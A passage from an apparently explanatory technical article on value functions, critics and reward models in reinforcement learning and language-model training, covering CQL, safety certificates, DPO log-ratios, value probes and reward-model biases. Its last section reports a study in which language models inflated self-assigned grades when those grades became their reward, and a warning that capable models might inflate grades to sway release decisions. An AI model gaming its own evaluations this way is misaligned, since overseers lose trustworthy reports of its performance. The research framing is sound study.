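Nagarajan and colleagues' alternative trains two Q-functions that share most of a network on different samples of experience. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47, and its overall score was 31% higher. Completely separate networks reduced overestimation further and often led to underestimation, but they improved the score by only 23%. When the researchers also stored separate experience for each network, overestimation fell again and performance became much worse. They conclude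 that less overestimation doesn't necessarily mean better play.

Double Q-learning only reduces errors that differ between its two value functions, which is the more serious limit for an owner correcting a goal. If both functions learned from levels where the coin was always beside the wall, both may overrate the wall, and checking one against the other won't correct that shared error.

### Conservative Q-learning

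Overestimation is worst when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, because it can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. *Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, lowers the values of actions that the agent favors but the data rarely contains. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

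Here $\mu$ is the distribution of actions the agent favors, $\beta$ is their distribution in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the learned value is $Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\mu(a)/\beta(a) - 1\right)$, where $y(a)$ is the value the data supports.

Under certain conditions, CQL provably does not overestimate the value of the learned policy. The CQL paper tests this on a simulated one-legged robot by subtracting each policy's true value from its predicted value. It compares CQL with a standard precaution against overestimation, which is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest estimate.

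| Recorded behavior | CQL | Lowest of 2 Q-functions | Lowest of 20 Q-functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

But CQL can be too pessimistic. Suppose the data contains a common action worth 10, taken 90% of the time, and a rare one worth 12, taken 10% of the time. The agent currently favors both equally. With $\alpha$ = 1, CQL estimates the common action's value at 10.44 and the rare one's at 8, so the agent wrongly chooses the common action. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimates are 10.04 and 11.6, and the agent correctly chooses the rare one.

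In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) confirm that CQL's performance depends heavily on $\alpha$. Their method can use a weaker penalty because it also learns from longer stretches of recorded rewards. On 15 simulated walking and hopping tasks, it averaged 83, compared with 67 for CQL and 50 for imitating the data. On eight tasks with a robot hand, CQL did no better than imitation.

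Such rankings need some caution. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often tune these methods by running them in the real environment, which the methods are supposed to avoid, and don't document how much they do so.

Pessimism can also make a new goal harder to learn. Suppose the owner relabels recordings of the corridor agent with the new reward, and almost all of them show it going right. CQL would then lower the value of "left", the action the agent now needs. Kim and Oh saw a related problem in agents that were trained with CQL and then learned by acting. The agents' performance dropped at first, and it dropped more when the penalty had been stronger.

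### Use a value function as a safety certificate

After changing an agent's goal, the owner has to check the result, and can use the same tests that distinguish one goal from another. The tests should start the agent in states it rarely visits, where old values are most likely to survive. If the owner can also say which states are unsafe, a value function can help keep the agent out of them.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, train a value function just for safety. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in a safe state, and the episode ends with a reward of 0 if it enters an unsafe one. With a discount of 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A state from which it must fail at the tenth step at the latest is worth at most

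$$\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.6$$

If every doomed state leads to failure within ten steps, any threshold between 9.6 and 100 separates the two groups. With a threshold near the middle of that range, a learned value function can be wrong by up to about 45 and still separate them. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 50.

The difference between the value and the threshold, $h(s) = V(s) - 50$, is then a *control barrier function*, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay safe. It must be negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is not negative, some action must lead to a state $s'$ with $h(s') \ge (1-c)\,h(s)$, where $c$ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. An agent that starts where $h$ is not negative then always has an action that keeps $h$ from becoming negative. The tester has to check only one step from each state, instead of every possible future.

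The certificate can also supervise a different agent, even one without a critic. If the safety Q-value of the agent's chosen action falls below 50, the system replaces that action with the safest one available.

Tan and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart. A standard Q-network kept the pole up for 493 of 500 steps when it chose the actions itself. But the two conditions held in only 48% of sampled states. When the network supervised an agent that acted at random, the pole stayed up for only about 9 steps. So a high return did not show that the network would work as a certificate. Limiting its output to the possible range and training it on examples of unsafe states raised the share of states where both conditions held to nearly 100%.

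Even the best version didn't prevent every failure. The checks covered a sample of states, so they gave statistical evidence of safety instead of a proof. Some networks met the conditions in more states than others, but they tended to classify fewer states as safe.

In further tests on three simulated walking robots, Tan and colleagues trained the certificates from recorded behavior. Recordings of random actions worked best for two of the robots, ahead of expert recordings. The certificates had to supervise random actions, and expert recordings contain few of the states those actions lead to. Tan and colleagues leave formal proofs for robots this complex to future work.

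A certificate covers only the unsafe states the owner has specified. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin also avoids buzzsaws and enemies, so it could satisfy a perfect safety certificate while pursuing the wrong goal.

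## Apply the comparison to language models

A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and its output is a probability for every possible token. Within a single answer, it needs no learned model of its environment, because each action just adds one token to the text.

Reinforcement learning may involve two networks besides the policy. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores complete answers. For math and code, a program that checks the answer often does the scoring instead. A critic estimates from a partial answer what score the complete one will get. Users normally interact only with the policy, so an outside inspector may not have access to the reward model or the critic.

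### PPO keeps a critic and GRPO drops it

PPO uses the critic to judge each part of an answer. The reward arrives only at the end, usually without discounting. If the critic's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 during one step of a math solution, then $\delta$ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and that step becomes less likely. (PPO usually mixes in later values of $\delta$ too.)

The critic is often as large as the policy. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, estimate that it roughly doubles the cost of training. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, avoids this cost by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards:

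$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers GRPO samples for a prompt are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also makes the correct opening steps of a wrong answer less likely. The group's mean is a crude estimate of the prompt's value, but no network stores it, so there is no value function to inspect after training.

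An inspector can still measure the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it 100 times and averaging the scores. If answers are scored right or wrong, the average estimates the model's chance of success with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Shan and colleagues check their critics against averages of this kind. The method needs a trustworthy scorer, and for a model that browses the web or talks to customers, it also needs a simulator.

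### Critics that write before they score

To get around the limits of a single pass through the network, Shan and colleagues' critic, GenAC, writes out its reasoning about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. It is trained first to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, and then on real outcomes with a reward of $1-(r-\hat{v})^2$, where $\hat{v}$ is its score divided by 10 and $r$ is 1 if the solution turns out to be correct and 0 if not.

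They tested how often each kind of critic could pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Candidate steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Written critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The written critic also generalized better. Its error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on the kind of problem both had trained on, and 48% lower on unfamiliar science questions. The effect on the policy was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six math benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Each GenAC training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step.

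In one example, the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. The written critic lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1 and explains the mistake, which is far more useful to a reader than the estimate alone. But the critic's reward depends only on the estimate, so training doesn't require the text to give the real reasons for it. The critic writes the text first, so the text can influence the estimate, but the estimate may also depend on things the text doesn't mention.

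An inspector could test this by deleting the sentence that identifies the mistake and letting the critic finish again. If the score stays at 0.1, the critic didn't need that sentence to reach it. The inspector could also change the policy's recent success rate, which is included in the critic's prompt, from 0.29 to 0.8. If the score changes but the explanation still discusses only the algebra, the explanation leaves out a cause of the score. Shan and colleagues report neither test.

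In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the critic gives its judgment as text. One language model fills every role, using different prompts. As critic, it describes what will probably happen after an action. It learns to do this much as a value function does, by matching its description to one that combines what actually happened next with its own forecast from that point. It then uses the forecast to critique the action, and the critique to revise it. The policy learns to produce the revised action directly.

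With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method solved 56% of simulated retail customer-service tasks, compared with 52% for PPO and 49% for GRPO. It had no advantage on competition math (72.7%, against 73.4% for PPO), where the whole answer counts as one action and the critic has no later events to predict.

Hong and colleagues checked whether the critiques tracked outcomes by having a separate model convert each critique into a probability of success. On retail tasks, these probabilities explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 18% for critiques from an untrained critic and 41% for an ordinary numerical critic. Some information is lost when the critique is written or when it is converted back to a number.

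These critiques are more likely than GenAC's reasoning to affect the model's actions, because the model reads them when it revises an action. When Hong and colleagues gave it raw records of other attempts instead of critiques, it solved only 35% of the retail tasks. This shows that the critiques help, but the model may still revise an action for reasons the critique does not state. The trained policy also acts without a critique, so a critique can show an inspector what training pushed the policy to do, but the inspector has to check separately what the policy learned.

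### Advantages in the log-probabilities

Even without a critic, a language model's probabilities can contain information about value. Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. If $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy in state $s$ should maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[Q(s,a) - \kappa\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

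The solution is to multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the token's Q-value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\kappa}\right)$$

$V(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the value of the state once the penalty is included. Taking logarithms gives

$$\kappa\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

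We can compute the left side from just the two models' probabilities and $\kappa$, and it equals the token's advantage on the right. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive this identity in *From r to Q* for models trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit people's choices without a separate reward model.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, only the third affects whether it is correct, and the reference model gets that token right half the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The best policy gets the third token right 88% of the time. Its scaled log-ratio is 0.28 for the right token and −0.72 for the wrong one, a difference of exactly 1. The log-ratio is zero for the other nine tokens. The log-ratios therefore show that the third token determined the reward, even though the reward came only at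 the end.

Rafailov and colleagues used a DPO model to score two summaries of a post about a job offer, one of which included a false salary of $250,000 and a false management title. The log-ratios hardly changed except at the false details. The researchers present this as a qualitative result and call for larger studies.

The identity recovers the reward only up to potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential, which is the same ambiguity that noisily optimal policies leave. The log-ratios over a whole answer sum to its reward minus $V$ at the prompt, so an inspector can compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt but not of answers to different prompts. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer in the example would not change the log-ratios.

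The identity also assumes that training reached the best policy. If it had stopped when the model got the third token right 70% of the time, the gap between the log-ratios would be 0.42, and the inspector would underestimate the reward by more than half. If training had no penalty, the formula doesn't apply at all. (Shan and colleagues dropped it when they trained their critic by reinforcement.)

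Negative log-ratios are also easy to misread. The average log-ratio over the reference model's choices can't be positive, and in the example it is (0.28 − 0.72)/2 = −0.22. When developers first train the reference model on the preferred answers, DPO should therefore make those answers less likely on average, even as it makes them more likely relative to the rejected ones. An inspector who saw only the drop in probability might conclude that the model had learned to avoid the preferred answers.

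The most serious problem is that the calculation never fails visibly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is optimal for *some* reward function on tokens, so the numbers will look like advantages even if nobody trained the model on a reward.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and recorded which tokens' *logits* rose most. (Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities, so the difference in logits equals the log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position.) In one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents, the logits for words such as "cake" and "culinary" rose even in unrelated text. Interpreting these differences as advantages would suggest that the model values cake, when it had only been trained on many documents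 about it.

Kocher and colleagues don't interpret the differences as advantages, and their method doesn't need that interpretation. In models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases in one pass over general text. It gives an inspector a list of things to test, much as attribution maps do for someone inspecting a critic.

### Steer a fixed model with values

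An owner can also use a value function to change a language model's answers without retraining the model. In *value-guided decoding*, a program considers several continuations and favors those with high estimated value. This creates a planner in which the policy proposes continuations and the value function serves as the leaf evaluation.

Rafailov and colleagues show that, for an ideal DPO model, searching for the most probable answer is equivalent to this kind of search. They tested the approach with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, as expected from the optimizer's curse.

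The log-ratios of a small model can also steer a large one:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{small,ref}}(a|s)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose a large model gives a frank reply a 20% chance and a flattering one 80%. Preference training has raised a small model's probability of the frank reply from 50% to 80%. With $w$ = 1, the combined system picks each reply half the time, and with $w$ = 2 it picks the frank one 80% of the time. The owner can adjust or remove this influence at any time. But the small model's advantages apply to answers that it finishes itself, so they may be wrong for an opening that only the large model could continue well.

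### Value signals inside the model

The policy's hidden layers may contain value estimates too. Choi and colleagues replace the critic in training with a linear probe on these layers. The probe uses the model's activations before and during an answer, along with the model's uncertainty about its tokens, to predict the chance of success on that prompt. It was competitive with a separate full-sized critic, and often more accurate, on models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. To avoid biasing training, they judge each answer against the probe's prediction from a different answer to the same prompt.

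The probe can provide a rough value function for a model trained without a critic. But it estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, which is closer to confidence than to a goal. Even if the estimate is accurate, the policy may not use it.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tried to test that. They found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden layer were enough to predict whether an answer would be correct, and named them "value neurons". Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer at a time cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Removing the value neurons hardly changed scores on factual questions, which they tested in one layer.

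Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply have large activations. Removing neurons that a standard method ranks as important also lowered accuracy, to 48.2% in one layer. Errors also have more chances to spread in long solutions than in short factual answers. A more direct test would raise or lower the supposed value signal partway through a solution and see whether the model abandons a good approach or persists with a bad one.

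In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found signals that resemble $\delta$, the prediction error that trains a critic. They had Llama 3 70B play a game described in its prompt, with two left-or-right choices and a reward after the second. They used a *sparse autoencoder* on Llama's activations, a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices. Switching it off made Llama play worse. Doing so also made Llama play less like a Q-learner, which switching off an unrelated feature did not do.

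In another experiment, Llama only had to predict the moves of separate Q-learning agents crossing a grid. It again had features that tracked prediction errors, with correlations of at least 0.75, and switching off four of them made its predictions worse. The values here belonged to the agents Llama was predicting, so an inspector who finds a value signal in a language model has to work out whose values it represents. This problem hardly arises with the corridor agent.

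Luo and colleagues, whose grid-walking models often chose worse moves than a probe on their activations, found the same gap in a simulated web shop. They estimated the value of clicking a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times. In about 40–44% of the decisions they tested, the probe identified the better product while the model preferred the worse one. The reverse happened in 8–13%.

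They then built a controller that uses the probe to pick an action and edits the model's activations to make that action more likely. Success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. The average reward in the shop rose for all three models, in the best case from 0.358 to 0.452. The probe's values became useful once the controller used them to influence the model's choice of action, although the probe may have computed some of those values itself.

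### Read the reward model

A reward model scores finished answers, and its scores don't depend on what the policy is likely to do next, so it avoids some of the ambiguity of a critic. It is also easy to test by editing one feature of an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way.

Researchers tested for length bias by comparing a wrong answer to each math problem with two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. An older reward model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favored short answers and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

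Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the activations for answers with and without the feature, took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1, and subtracted that direction from each activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, with little effect on general accuracy. It did not work well for flattery or for the writing styles of particular language models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

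These tests cover only biases that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations for a reward model's choices and checks them against edited answers. It used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases, including ones toward padding and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against the biases it found improved three reward models on tests of such weaknesses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the explanation into the reward model, so an inspector can trace each score to a few readable features.

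Reward models trained for similar purposes can disagree widely. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models rank single-token answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. An inspector therefore needs the exact reward model that trained the policy. Even then, the policy may not have learned that model's biases. For example, if the reward model favors flattery but the policy never produced any in training, the policy would never have been rewarded for it. The inspector therefore has to test the policy too, by making the same edits to its prompts as to the reward model's and checking whether its answers change.

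### When a model grades its own work

Some training methods have a language model grade its own answers. If that grade becomes the reward, the model can raise its reward just by writing a higher grade. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

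They trained each model with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, subtracting a running average of past rewards instead of using a critic. These are the conditions, with the amount by which the models' grades exceeded their real scores on summarization:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Excess of grade over real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Real score | |
| Honest | Yes | Real score | about 0.55 |
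| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade was the reward, its reward on summarization rose to about 0.95 while its real score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. On film reviews, the reward exceeded the real score by only about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and remain fairly good at the task.

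The important comparison is between the last two rows, because the model wrote a grade in both and only the source of the reward differed. Even the 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the real score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score low.

The experiment confirms that training reinforces grade inflation when it is rewarded, but doesn't show that the models came to pursue reward. As in Turner's argument, training may have produced only a habit of writing high grades. To test which of these happened, an inspector could change the rule after training so that low grades earn the reward, and explain the change in the prompt. A model that pursued reward and understood the change would start writing low grades at once, while a model with only the habit would keep writing high ones.

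Taking the grade out of the reward removed the immediate incentive in these small models, but Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether its developers release it, even if the grades never affected its reward.
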